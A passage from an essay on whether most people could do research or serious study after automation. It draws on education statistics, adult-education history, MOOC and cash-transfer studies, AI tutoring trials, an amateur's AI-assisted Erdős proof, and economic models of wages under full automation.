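The table combines these figures to estimate roughly where 1,000 young adults in an average OECD country would leave the path to research. It uses the American underemployment rate for graduates of all ages and the one-in-eight estimate from engineering, because there are no equivalent OECD averages.

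| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Young adults | 1,000 |
| Finished upper secondary school | 870 |
| Have a bachelor's degree or higher | 425 |
| Work in a job that usually needs a degree | about 280 |
| Have a doctorate | about 10 |
| Could become professors if posts do not grow | about 1 |

The steepest fall by far comes between the degree and the doctorate. Each earlier stage loses at most about half of the people who reached the one before, but only about one graduate in 40 has a doctorate, largely because there are few funded places. Schooling up to upper secondary level has reached almost everyone in some countries, and knowledge-intensive work has reached perhaps a quarter of young adults in rich countries. No country has come close to giving most people work in research, so the historical precedent does not extend that far.

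### Who becomes an inventor or a professor

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors to see how much their parents had earned. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. The gaps by race and sex were similarly large. Unless ability differs greatly between families, these gaps suggest that research does not select people only by ability and interest.

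Bell and colleagues used test scores from early childhood to check whether rich children are more likely to become inventors because they are better at mathematics and science. Differences in the scores explained relatively little of the gap. Poor children with high scores were still much less likely to invent anything than rich children with high scores.

Their main explanation is exposure. Children who grew up near inventors, or in families with inventors, were more likely to become inventors, and in the same kinds of technology. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if they grew up around women who invented in that field. General ability would not explain why a child who grew up near makers of medical devices went on to invent medical devices, so these children probably learned from the adults around them what inventors do and that it was a possible career.

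University teachers come from an even narrower background in one respect. A survey of professors at American universities, published in 2022 by the computer scientist Allison Morgan and colleagues, found that they were many times more likely than other people to have a parent with a doctorate. The difference was greatest at the most prestigious universities. A child of academics knows from an early age how a doctorate works, which universities matter and whom to ask for advice. Roy and colleagues also cite research showing that a fifth of American universities trained nearly 80% of the professors hired between 2011 and 2020. This concentration is partly due to large universities awarding more doctorates, but it makes an early choice of university very important.

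For most of the world, country of birth matters more than any of this. In 2020 the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule published a study of people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for national teams. They compared contestants with the same score from richer and poorer countries. Those from poorer countries were less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics and published less research. All the contestants had enough schooling to reach the Olympiad and had proved their ability there, but those from poorer countries lacked later opportunities, such as a good university, money to study abroad or a job that left time for mathematics.

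Women are a much larger group whose ability is underused in research. They are 31.4% of the world's researchers, according to the UN Statistics Division, although in rich countries young women are more likely than young men to have a degree. If women did research at the same rate as men, the world would have about 37% more researchers. Women are 46.8% of researchers in Central Asia but 23.8% in Eastern Asia. Their talent for research is unlikely to differ that much between the two regions.

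This evidence supports the optimist's case that far more people could do research than do it now, but it does not show that almost everyone could. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 children from poorer families becomes an inventor, and ten in 1,000 from the richest. If every child had the same chances as the richest, there would be several times as many inventors, but they would still be only 1% of the population. Perhaps many more of the richest children could invent something if they tried, but we can't tell how many from the share who do.

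The sceptic can point out that these barriers remained after mass schooling. The United States has had free high schools for about a century, and its poorer children still rarely become inventors or professors. Free schooling did not give them the contacts, advice and money that children of richer or better-educated parents already had.

The shortage of posts also limits what removing the barriers would achieve. If the number of professorships is fixed, an Olympiad contestant from a poor country who becomes a professor takes a post that someone else would have had. Mathematics would probably gain, because a more talented person would be doing it, and the competition would be fairer. But the number of mathematicians would not change.

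## What people do with free time and free teaching

People who never get a research post can still study, and they can do research in inexpensive subjects such as number theory. Over the past two centuries, several schemes have offered adults advanced teaching that they did not need for a job. In each case, a small share of people worked seriously for years, but most never came or soon left.

### Workers who studied in the evenings

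In 1800 George Birkbeck, a professor in Glasgow, began giving free science lectures to craftsmen. London got a mechanics' institute, a club with lectures and a library for working men, in 1823, and hundreds of towns followed. In 1851 James Hudson counted about 600 institutes in England, with roughly 100,000 members, or about one adult in 100. Many members were clerks and shopkeepers, and some institutes dropped their science courses in favour of newspapers and popular lectures. But manual workers at the time often worked 60 hours a week and many had little schooling, so these figures are a poor guide to what they would have done with free days.

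The Workers' Educational Association, which Albert Mansbridge founded in 1903, asked much more of its students. In its tutorial classes, about 30 people promised to meet a university tutor every week for three winters and to write regular essays, though they got no degree. The economic historian R. H. Tawney taught the first classes in 1908, in the pottery town of Longton and the cotton town of Rochdale. The Oxford historian A. L. Smith read some of the students' essays and judged a quarter of them equal to first-class work by Oxford undergraduates. Smith supported the movement, so he may have been generous, but his judgment is still some of the best evidence that people with little schooling could do advanced work.

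By 1914 the tutorial classes had a little over 3,000 students, out of a British workforce of about 20 million. The universities had few tutors to send, so more people may have wanted a place than got one.

In *The Intellectual Life of the British Working Classes* (2001), the historian Jonathan Rose used memoirs, library records and surveys to show how widely some manual workers read. Miners in South Wales, for example, paid for their own libraries out of their wages. Rose gives strong evidence that some ordinary workers were interested in difficult books. But workers who wrote memoirs were probably keener readers than their neighbours, and most borrowers took out novels, so we can't tell from the book how many would have studied seriously.

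The Open University, which began teaching in Britain in 1971, is the largest of these experiments. It required no entry qualifications, and students worked at home with printed texts and television programmes. About 24,000 people enrolled in the first year, and more than two million have studied there since. Roughly half of the early students eventually earned a degree, though most had jobs and families. But schoolteachers were the largest group in the first intake, and a degree could raise a teacher's pay. The university's record shows that many adults can finish a degree without entry qualifications, but it doesn't show how many would do so without the prospect of higher pay.

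### The leisured rich

Most of these students had little free time. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* looks at people who had plenty, starting with eighteenth-century aristocrats. The duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier at Versailles, spent much of his life on disputes about rank, such as who could wear a particular hat in front of a duke. Courtiers went to plays by Molière mainly to see who else was there. The historian Antoine Lilti went through the papers left by members of the Paris salons, which have a better reputation, and found that they talked mostly about politics and each other.

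Collier's closest modern example comes from the sociologist Susan Ostrander, who interviewed upper-class women in an American city in 1984. The women had never expected to work, and they spent much of their time on the boards of operas, hospitals and charities, raising money from people they already knew. About a third disliked it but felt they had to. One woman said she was satisfied by "that illusion of being useful".

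Collier thinks people can live without paid work but not without other people's respect. When jobs don't provide that respect, people get it from belonging to a group, and they spend their time on whatever the group values. Among working-class Italian Americans in 1950s Boston, a boy who did too well at school risked being bullied mercilessly.

These examples count against the idea that free time alone produces scholars, but Collier chose them, and other examples would support it better. Charles Darwin lived on inherited money, as did many other gentlemen who collected fossils or studied the stars when science was a respectable hobby for their class. Nobody has counted what share of the leisured rich did serious scholarship, though it was surely a small minority. If Collier is right about respect, that share could rise in a society that admired learning more.

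### Free courses from Harvard and MIT

In 2012 Harvard and MIT founded edX, a website where anyone could take their massive open online courses, or MOOCs, for free. In *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente analysed every course the two universities ran on the site up to May 2018. The courses had 5.63 million learners and 12.67 million registrations. More than half of those who registered never opened the course, and learners spent an average of about eight and a half hours on the site.

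The share who finished depended heavily on how committed people were at the start. The groups in this table overlap.

| Learners in 2017–18 | Number | Finished the course |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened a course | 980,589 | 3.1% |
| Those who said they meant to finish | 42,005 | 15.4% |
| Those who paid for a certificate | 46,326 | 46.0% |

People who paid made up less than 5% of those who opened a course but about 70% of those who finished. Paying may have kept people going, since they had money at stake and wanted the certificate. People who were already determined were probably also more willing to pay.

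A low completion rate for online courses is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because many people only wanted to look around or watch a few lectures. From 2013 to 2018, learners completed about 293,000 courses, or about 59,000 a year, which is a lot for almost no extra cost. But Harvard and MIT have roughly 35,000 students on campus, and if each finishes six courses a year, they complete more than three times as many courses as the online learners did.

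Most online learners did not return for another course. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38% took another course the next year, but only about 10% of those who first registered in 2016–17 did. The number of new learners peaked at 1.1 million in 2015–16 and halved the next year.

The courses were open to the whole world, but people in rich countries used them most. In 2017–18, people in countries that the UN rates very high on human development, a measure that combines income, health and education, earned 69% of the certificates, though these countries have about a fifth of the world's population. People in the least developed countries earned 1.4%. In Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's figures, these highly rated countries accounted for about 62% of the growth in enrolments between 2012–13 and 2015–16, though they write that nearly all the growth came from the most affluent countries.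 Enrolment overstates how much people in poor countries gained. About 0.5% of enrolments from the least developed countries led to a certificate, compared with 1.5% from the most developed, partly because certificates cost money.

Since then, the industry has turned towards training for jobs. By 2018 edX was partnering with universities to sell online master's degrees to professionals who could expect a return on the fees. In *2026s fastest growing skills and top learning trends from 2025*, Coursera, the largest such company, reports 191 million registered learners in 2025 and strong demand for skills such as project management and the use of AI. In May 2026 it merged with its rival Udemy to form a platform "built for workers and employers", in the words of Axios' *Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant* (2026). Most of the popular new courses of 2024 came from companies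 instead of universities, according to a list by Dhawal Shah, who runs a catalogue of online courses.

Demand for online learning is large and growing, but much of it comes from people who want a better job. That part would probably shrink fastest if pay for skills disappeared. In 2019, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente suggested that the history of MOOCs should make people cautious about the next educational technology, and mentioned AI as a possible example.

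### Three years of extra money

Free courses leave people with the same jobs and bills as before. A large American experiment eased those constraints a little. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. For three years, two non-profit organisations gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and $50 a month to the rest. The larger payment was unconditional and raised the average household's income by about 40%. Participants used a phone app to record how they spent their time.

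Recipients worked about one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. They used the time mainly for leisure and spent a little more time travelling. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on self-improvement. Overall, recipients earned no more degrees than the comparison group.

Young adults may have responded differently. Recipients in their twenties worked about 1.8 fewer hours a week and spent about 1.1 more hours on higher education, according to *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, an analysis by CBPP, an American think tank that favours income support. Those in their thirties spent 0.6 fewer hours on it, which is why the overall average hardly changed. Elizabeth Rhodes, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Onello, *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?*, that more recipients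 under 30 had enrolled, even after the payments ended.

The difference could be partly luck, as CBPP acknowledges, because the researchers tested many outcomes. Vivalt and colleagues found no statistically reliable increase in the years of education that young recipients completed. But there was a similar difference when the American government tested income support in the 1970s. People aged 16 to 21 became 8.8 percentage points more likely to be in school and 12.6 points less likely to be working.

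This evidence is more useful for understanding what keeps young people out of college than for predicting what people would do after automation. The payments lasted only three years, so nobody could afford to give up work for good. A 24-year-old who enrolled could still expect a degree to lead to a better job, and the money helped her pay for the degree. Under full automation she would have more money and time but no better job to study for. The finding that people used extra time for leisure is probably more relevant, though an hour or two a week is a small change compared with losing a whole job.

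The economists Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis used American time diaries to study what people did with the working hours they lost in the recession after 2007. About half of the time went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30% to housework and similar tasks. Time spent on education also rose, but by much less. Unemployment is a poor model for a world of plenty, since many people who lost work were short of money and anxious about finding a job.

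Retired people are a better comparison. Americans over 75 read for about 45 minutes a day on average, several times as long as teenagers, and watch television for more than four hours. Many of them are in poor health, and they had less schooling than younger generations. Still, most have a pension and no job, like our retired bus driver, and few have taken up demanding subjects such as number theory.

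### How well AI tutors teach

A free lecture is the same for every student, and someone who gets lost has nobody to ask. AI tutors could solve that problem. Several randomised trials suggest that they can teach well when an adult has designed the lesson and students are expected to take part.

At Harvard, the physicist Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught undergraduates one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in a well-run class, in random order. Students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, according to the summary in *One Click Away*. In Nigeria, a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone ran six weeks of after-school English sessions in which secondary pupils used Microsoft's AI model Copilot with a teacher's guidance. In Ghana, pupils at 11 schools used an AI mathematics tutor called Rori on WhatsApp in school twice a week.

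Researchers usually report such gains in standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would lift an average student above about 58% of the comparison group, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Trial | Gain in standard deviations | Share of the comparison group an average student would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics, after one lesson | more than 0.6 | over 70% |
| Ghana, mathematics on WhatsApp | 0.36 | 64% |
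| Nigeria, six weeks of English | 0.23 | 59% |
| Tennessee, a full year of active use of Khan Academy and its tutor | 0.14 | 56% |
| Human tutoring, average of many trials | about 0.3 | 62% |

The Harvard gain is the largest, but it comes from a test taken right after a single lesson at one of the world's most selective universities. The Tennessee gain comes from ordinary schools over a much longer period, and the AI probably caused little of it.

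Newer trials are mostly encouraging. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with an expert human tutor for the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school. One AI tutor produced equivalent gains at about a 900th of the cost per point. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), lecturers built AI tools for their own courses, and the 7,200 students did better on supervised exams where they had the tools. Online records showed no increase in their engagement with the course.

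The more important test for advanced study is what students can do afterwards without the AI. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, ordinary access to GPT-4 lowered students' exam results. A version that withheld solutions prevented this fall, but its users still learned no more than students who practised with a textbook and notes, according to *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026).

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got a more hopeful result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher on a test a week later, both taken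 without AI. They also reported enjoying the task more.

How the students used AI seems to have mattered. About 61% of those who used it worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and they still did better a week later. The 9% who mostly had it write for them had lost their advantage by then. But the students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Different conditions may explain why the result was better than Bastani's. Both groups studied for the same short period with supervisors in the room and were paid according to their results, so students gained little by using the AI to finish early, whereas at home a student can save an hour by letting the AI write the essay.

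Few of these trials involve anything close to research. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) comes closer, since it covers 148 undergraduates learning to write mathematical proofs. Students who got an AI tutor earlier did better on homework but not on exams. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider literature and found little evidence on whether students remember what they learn or can apply it to new problems, which is what a researcher needs most.

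### How many students use a tutor unprompted

Even a very good tutor helps only the students who use it. In the Tennessee trial, the software was free, pupils had time set aside for it in the school day, and the tutor was one click away. 96% of pupils tried the tutor at least once, but the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

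Other figures are even lower. About 15% of students with access to Khan Academy's AI tutor chose to use it, according to Khan Academy data reported in an article by the McGraw Prize, an American education award. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutor in two school districts. Students were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other.

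Sal Khan has drawn the same conclusion. In WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he compared the tutor to a teacher who sits at the back of the class and waits for students to ask for help: "Some will; most won't". He later told Chalkbeat that the Tennessee results had highlighted "how much motivation matters". His 2015 talk had instead treated the pace of lessons and the shortage of individual attention as the main obstacles.

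Pupils use learning software more when adults require it. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports on an Indian trial in which schools set aside time for Khan Academy, supervised the pupils and monitored their progress. Weekly use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks. Designers can also build AI help into exercises so that pupils get it when they make mistakes. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* and found small gains a week later that may have been due to chance.

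Schoolchildren who are behind in mathematics did not choose the subject and may be the hardest people to motivate. An adult who wants to understand relativity might use a tutor for hours every evening. But few of the MOOC learners finished, though most were adults who had chosen their own courses. After automation, adults would study without a school's supervision unless they chose to enroll in one.

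### The dispute over motivation

The writer Roman Leventov thinks that most people would not choose difficult study. In *Will people be motivated to learn difficult disciplines and skills*, he lists four reasons why people learn hard things:

- **Pay.** Automation removes this reason.
- **Helping others.** This weakens too, because a capable AI would help them better.
- **Competition.** Leventov expects people to compete at things like sport, poker and chess, which many still play although computers are far stronger.
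- **Interest in the subject.** He thinks this is rare, and that people who have it were either born with it or grew up in a family that cultivated it.

He adds that he is probably among the most curious 10% of people, but he struggles to read dry books and papers just for the knowledge.

Leventov puts the chance that at least 30% of people would flourish through demanding mental pursuits at under 10%, but this is a guess without data. He assumes that AI is safe and that people have not merged with machines. The 30% could include people absorbed in chess or in developing a taste for art, so he presumably expects far fewer to take up science.

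Several people replied to his post, saying he overrates money. In the discussion, Leventov argued that people now learn difficult skills because they need a stable income, which few can earn from chess or bodybuilding. Without that need, he said, more people would choose such hobbies, which are easier to start and more immediately enjoyable. One commenter answered that a mathematics professor could usually earn more in business, so the people who reach the highest levels already care about something other than money. The commenter expected more people to reach a professor's level once nobody had to earn a living.

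Both could be right, because the number of highly educated people could fall while the number able to do research rises. Of 1,000 young adults in a typical rich country, about 425 have at least a bachelor's degree and about 10 have a doctorate. Suppose that after automation three quarters of the degree students no longer enrolled, but three times as many people did the equivalent of a doctorate because they had the time and no longer depended on funded places. There would then be about 106 graduates and 30 people with research training.

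In *Envisioning Education in a Post-Work Leisure-Based Society* (2020), the psychologist Eugene Matusov describes a course he taught without grades, in which students chose the topics. One student said she loved the course but kept missing it because she had a job and exams to prepare for in other courses. Matusov blames the pressure to survive, and argues that people could study what they care about if society met their basic needs. That pressure would be gone after automation. But the student also said she would have put in enough time if the course had been graded, though she would probably have enjoyed it less, so some people may need a deadline even for work they love.

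None of the free courses or evening classes attracted close to 30% of the people they were open to. But most of those people had to earn a living, so participation would probably be higher if nobody had to. Even if only 2% of the world's roughly six billion adults studied seriously for the sake of learning, that would be 120 million people, about ten times the number of researchers today.

### Can schools teach people to like studying?

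Leventov's remark about families raises the possibility that more people would enjoy study after a different childhood. *What Will We Do?*, a 2026 essay on life after automation, makes this its main argument. According to the essay, people learn to enjoy serious reading, art and political debate in childhood, with guidance from others who already take them seriously, and adults who missed this will not acquire the taste just because their jobs disappear. The essay also accepts that only a minority of people have a strong interest in ideas, and that others may find the same satisfaction in a craft or a sport.

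The essay's evidence is mainly about reading. In 2022, 48.5% of Americans read a book for pleasure, down from 61% in 1992, and a fifth of the population read most of the books. The share of 13-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 27% in 2012 to 14% in 2023. The essay also mentions research in which attitudes formed by late adolescence accounted for about a third of the differences in how much people read 40 years later.

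A third is a lot over such a long period, but other things account for the remaining two thirds. The third may itself partly reflect inherited temperament or family background, which would affect people's reading at both 17 and 57. So the essay's claim that the opportunity closes in youth is probably too strong. Tawney's pottery workers and many Open University students began serious study as adults, although they may have acquired the taste for it earlier.

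One reader commented that the essay caricatures schools, which already run sports clubs, teach through inquiry and try to develop the whole child. The author admitted that the proposal would be hard to carry out on a large scale, because it needs teachers who love a subject and have time for each pupil. Such teachers are scarce, and results so far suggest AI tutors are poor substitutes, since most pupils hardly talk to them.

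If the argument is even partly right, it strengthens the case for schools but weakens the historical precedent. Schools are the only institutions that reach nearly every child, so they are the obvious place to cultivate an interest in learning. But the spread of schooling mainly shows that countries can get almost everyone to attend and learn the basics, not that they can get people to enjoy study. The share of American adults who read books for pleasure fell between 1992 and 2022, even though the share with a degree rose substantially. Phones and the internet probably explain much of that fall.

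Some features of schools might even discourage curiosity. When Matusov asks future teachers to imagine that a class has been cancelled, most are delighted, though they agree they would be disappointed if a film were cancelled. Without a job market that relies on grades, schools could drop some of the tests that make lessons feel like a chore. But tests also make many pupils work, and without them some pupils might read more while others stopped studying altogether.

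Any such change would be slow. A child who starts school at five in 2027 will turn 18 in 2040. A government that wanted a generation to enjoy study by then would have to begin while parents and employers still expect schools to prepare children for work.

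## What AI changes about entry to advanced work and the demand for it

Schools may need a generation to change, but AI has already helped a few adults without advanced training contribute to research. The best known is Liam Price, a 23-year-old who had dropped out of college when he obtained a proof of a 60-year-old conjecture in April 2026. But AI that can help amateurs prove theorems may also leave less work for professional mathematicians.

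### A proof from one prompt

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind thousands of problems. One, which he posed with two colleagues in 1966, concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Each number *n* in the set adds 1 ÷ (*n* × ln *n*) to a score, so large numbers add very little. The set of all prime numbers has the highest score of any primitive set, about 1.64. Erdős and his colleagues conjectured that a set containing only very large numbers could not score much more than 1. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had proved an upper limit of about 1.40 for such sets and then got stuck.

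Price knew none of this history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. On an idle Monday afternoon, he gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, as he sometimes did with Erdős problems. The model found a proof in about 80 minutes and wrote it up in another 30, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

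In simplified form, the argument goes like this:

1. Start with a very large number and keep dividing it by one of its factors, chosen at random, until you reach 1. From 12, for example, the rule in the proof leads to 6 with a probability of 28%, to 4 with 44% and to 3 with 28%.
2. Each number in this chain divides all the numbers before it. A primitive set contains no two numbers like that, so the chain can pass through the set at most once.
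3. The probabilities that the chain passes through each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1.
4. If you pick the starting number in the right way, the probability of passing through a large number *n* is almost exactly 1 ÷ (*n* × ln *n*), which is what *n* adds to the score.
5. The score of a set of very large numbers therefore can't be much more than 1.

The proof then needed a good deal of work from mathematicians. Price sent it to his friend Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, shortened it. They found that the model had used a formula well known in related parts of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of problem.

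Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and four others then used the method to prove several more results, published in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4 Pro had produced the first proofs of Price's problem and one other result on its own, and it helped with others. The human authors produced and reviewed the final versions.

Almost anyone could have done Price's part. In the discussion on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao pointed out that people were running these models on Erdős problems thousands of times and mostly reporting the successes, so a single success could be luck, and he suggested repeating the experiment. Arb Research gave the same problem to GPT-5.4 Pro ten times and told it not to search the internet. Eight runs claimed a proof. The model could therefore solve this problem fairly reliably, and Price's main contribution was to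 try it first.

### What kind of access Price had

Price had plenty of opportunity. An AI researcher had given him a subscription to the best public version of ChatGPT, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website where anyone can post a solution to an Erdős problem. Barreto found experts willing to read Price's results.

That kind of help is hard to get. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom says that people without much mathematical background now post AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody has read or will read. Price succeeded partly because few others were doing the same thing, and Lichtman could not read all the proofs if a million people sent him theirs.

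Price had much less of the capability, and he says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the solutions he gets. In December 2025 he and Barreto announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved entirely on its own. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper.

There was clear demand for the proof, and Price's co-authors shared the credit with him. But they didn't particularly need him, since anyone with a subscription could have obtained the proof. The demand for amateurs who prompt AI systems may also be short-lived. Most of the early AI solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, which surprised Bloom. But in May 2026 OpenAI used an internal model to disprove one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, and in August it announced solutions to three more of his problems.

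Wouter van Doorn is a better example of what open access can do. He works for a customer service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics about ten years ago. In November 2025 he posted progress on an Erdős problem that he had made without AI. Tao replied that he had found a flaw in the argument, but van Doorn convinced him that it was right, and the two went on to collaborate. The website gave him readers for work he could already do. His case suggests that some people outside universities can do research if others will look at their work, but he had studied mathematics at university for several years.

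Tao hopes that many more people will take part in advanced mathematics. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that people used to need years of study and a doctorate to contribute to the frontier of mathematics, but that someone at high-school level could now make "a real contribution". He added that students would still need credentials for a while. He also said that AI had made it almost effortless to come up with ideas, so the difficulty was now in checking them, and that journals were receiving a flood of AI-written papers.

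### Smaller gaps between experts and others

Several experiments have found that AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker workers. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) describes one in which Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to marketers, consultants and other professionals and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. That half took about 40% less time, and its weakest writers did about as well as the average writer without ChatGPT. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer service agents whose software suggested replies. Productivity rose by about 14% on average and by more among new agents, who became as good as experienced ones in three months instead of ten.

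Not every experiment found an improvement. When Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI tool that was at least as accurate as nearly two thirds of them, the radiologists' diagnoses did not improve. They often overrode the AI's confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones.

AI can narrow the gap between stronger and weaker workers without making the weaker ones more capable. In Gao's model of students, the AI can attempt the easiest 75% of problems and gets 90% of those right. Without AI, one student solves 50% of the problems and another solves 70%. With AI, they solve 72.5% and 74.5%. The gap falls from 20 points to 2, although neither student has learned anything. Employers also have less reason to prefer the better student, because hiring her instead of the other now adds only 2 points.

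### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor thinks AI could let nurses, paralegals and other workers without elite training do tasks now done by doctors, lawyers and engineers. His example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe medicine. American nurses and doctors created the job in the 1960s, against opposition from the doctors' main lobbying group. The number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and the median salary was $125,900. Autor mainly credits new training and changes in the law, but electronic records also helped.

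His argument depends on three assumptions. Workers need basic training in the field, because someone must take over when a procedure goes wrong. Professions and governments must let them do the work. And people must want much more healthcare, education or legal advice when these become cheaper, or else the new experts will only compete with the old ones for the same customers.

The nurse practitioner is therefore an encouraging example only for people who already have a good deal of education. Price had little training, but he worked on mathematics, where a wrong proof posted on a website harms nobody. A wrong prescription can kill a patient, so untrained people are likely to get into mathematics sooner than into medicine.

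Autor does not describe his essay as a forecast. He wrote in early 2024 that AI was unreliable with facts and numbers, but AI has since proved major theorems. If AI no longer needs a person to step in when something goes wrong, the nurse's training and the doctor's both lose their value.

In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Neil Thompson set out a more general theory. Most jobs combine tasks that need expertise with tasks that do not. A bookkeeper, for example, needs expertise to judge doubtful entries but not to copy figures from receipts. The effect of automation depends on which kind of task it takes over.

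- **Software copies the figures.** The bookkeeper spends the whole day on judgement, so the job now requires more expertise. Fewer people can do it, and those who can earn more.
- **Software judges the entries.** The bookkeeper only scans receipts. Many more people can do the job, so it pays less.

Using descriptions of American jobs over four decades, Autor and Thompson found that wages rose and employment fell where automation had removed the less expert tasks. The opposite happened where it had removed the expert tasks. In his essay, Autor gives the example of London taxi drivers, who spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation apps made that knowledge no longer economically necessary. Radar and two-way radio, by contrast, made the work of air traffic controllers possible.

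This undercuts the hope that AI will open well-paid expert work to everyone, because the changes that let more people in also lower the pay. Price's proof involved both kinds of task. Almost anyone could enter the prompt, and it would be hard to charge much for doing so. Few people could have found the useful idea in the raw proof, so Lichtman's part may have become more valuable, at least until AI writes clearer proofs. The theory assumes that some tasks remain for people, so it does not cover full automation.

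### Wages after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AI could do all economically valuable work. The model rests on these assumptions:

- With enough computing power, AI can do any kind of work, including physical work through robots and social work such as therapy.
- Computing power keeps growing without limit, but is finite at any moment.
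- Competitive markets pay workers and owners of computers according to what each adds to output.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at the same level without holding back growth. Producing energy and advancing science are bottleneck work, while live performance and literature are supplementary. Restrepo suggests that academic economics may be supplementary too. In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may do some of the supplementary work alone.

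Wages then depend on the cost of the computing that would replace a worker. Suppose that replacing an hour of an engineer's work takes ten units of computing, and each unit could add $4 to output elsewhere. An employer would pay the engineer up to $40 an hour, the value of the computing saved. If the country built a thousand times as many computers, the economy would grow enormously, but the engineer would still save ten units worth $4 each and earn $40. In a version of the model where AI also speeds up science, each unit of computing becomes more productive over time, and the equations imply that wages would rise too, though more slowly than output.

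The cost of computing would also limit pay for supplementary work. If a musician cost more than the computing needed to replace her, automating her work would save money.

As computing grows, almost all income goes to the people who own the computers. Restrepo cites estimates that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸. With eight billion people, workers' share of income would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

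Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as today's, because a group of workers could always move to an area without AI and produce what they used to produce. If competitive employers still hire them in the AI economy, their work must be worth at least as much there. The argument weakens if the workers would need land or energy that AI companies could outbid them for, though Restrepo thinks AI would limit this problem by expanding the supply of such resources. The result also applies only to total wages, so experts who are highly paid today could lose a great deal. Their pay would drop at once if better software made it possible to automate the last task that only they could do.

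The model implies very low pay for researchers. Quanta Magazine reports that a Google DeepMind team's AI system tried 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost $300, including the failures, each solution cost about $12,000. A mathematician who needed a year to solve one of them would earn about $12,000 for that year's work, and less as computing became cheaper. Anyone could still do research, but few people could make a living from it, and she would do better to look for work that is more expensive to automate.

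Restrepo also thinks people would lose the sense that others depend on them. If half of today's workers stopped working, the economy would collapse, but after full automation "we would not be missed".

The weakest assumption in Restrepo's model may be that people do not care who does the work. Restrepo treats the human touch as something extra computing can make up for, and asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist when a far better machine was available. Some people probably would, and if they spent more on human company as they grew richer, wages in such work could keep rising past the model's limit.

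### Young graduates' jobs

Economists are already looking for early signs of falling demand for people starting their careers. The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It uses monthly payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for a large share of American employers, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From late 2022 to mid-2025, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. The number of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

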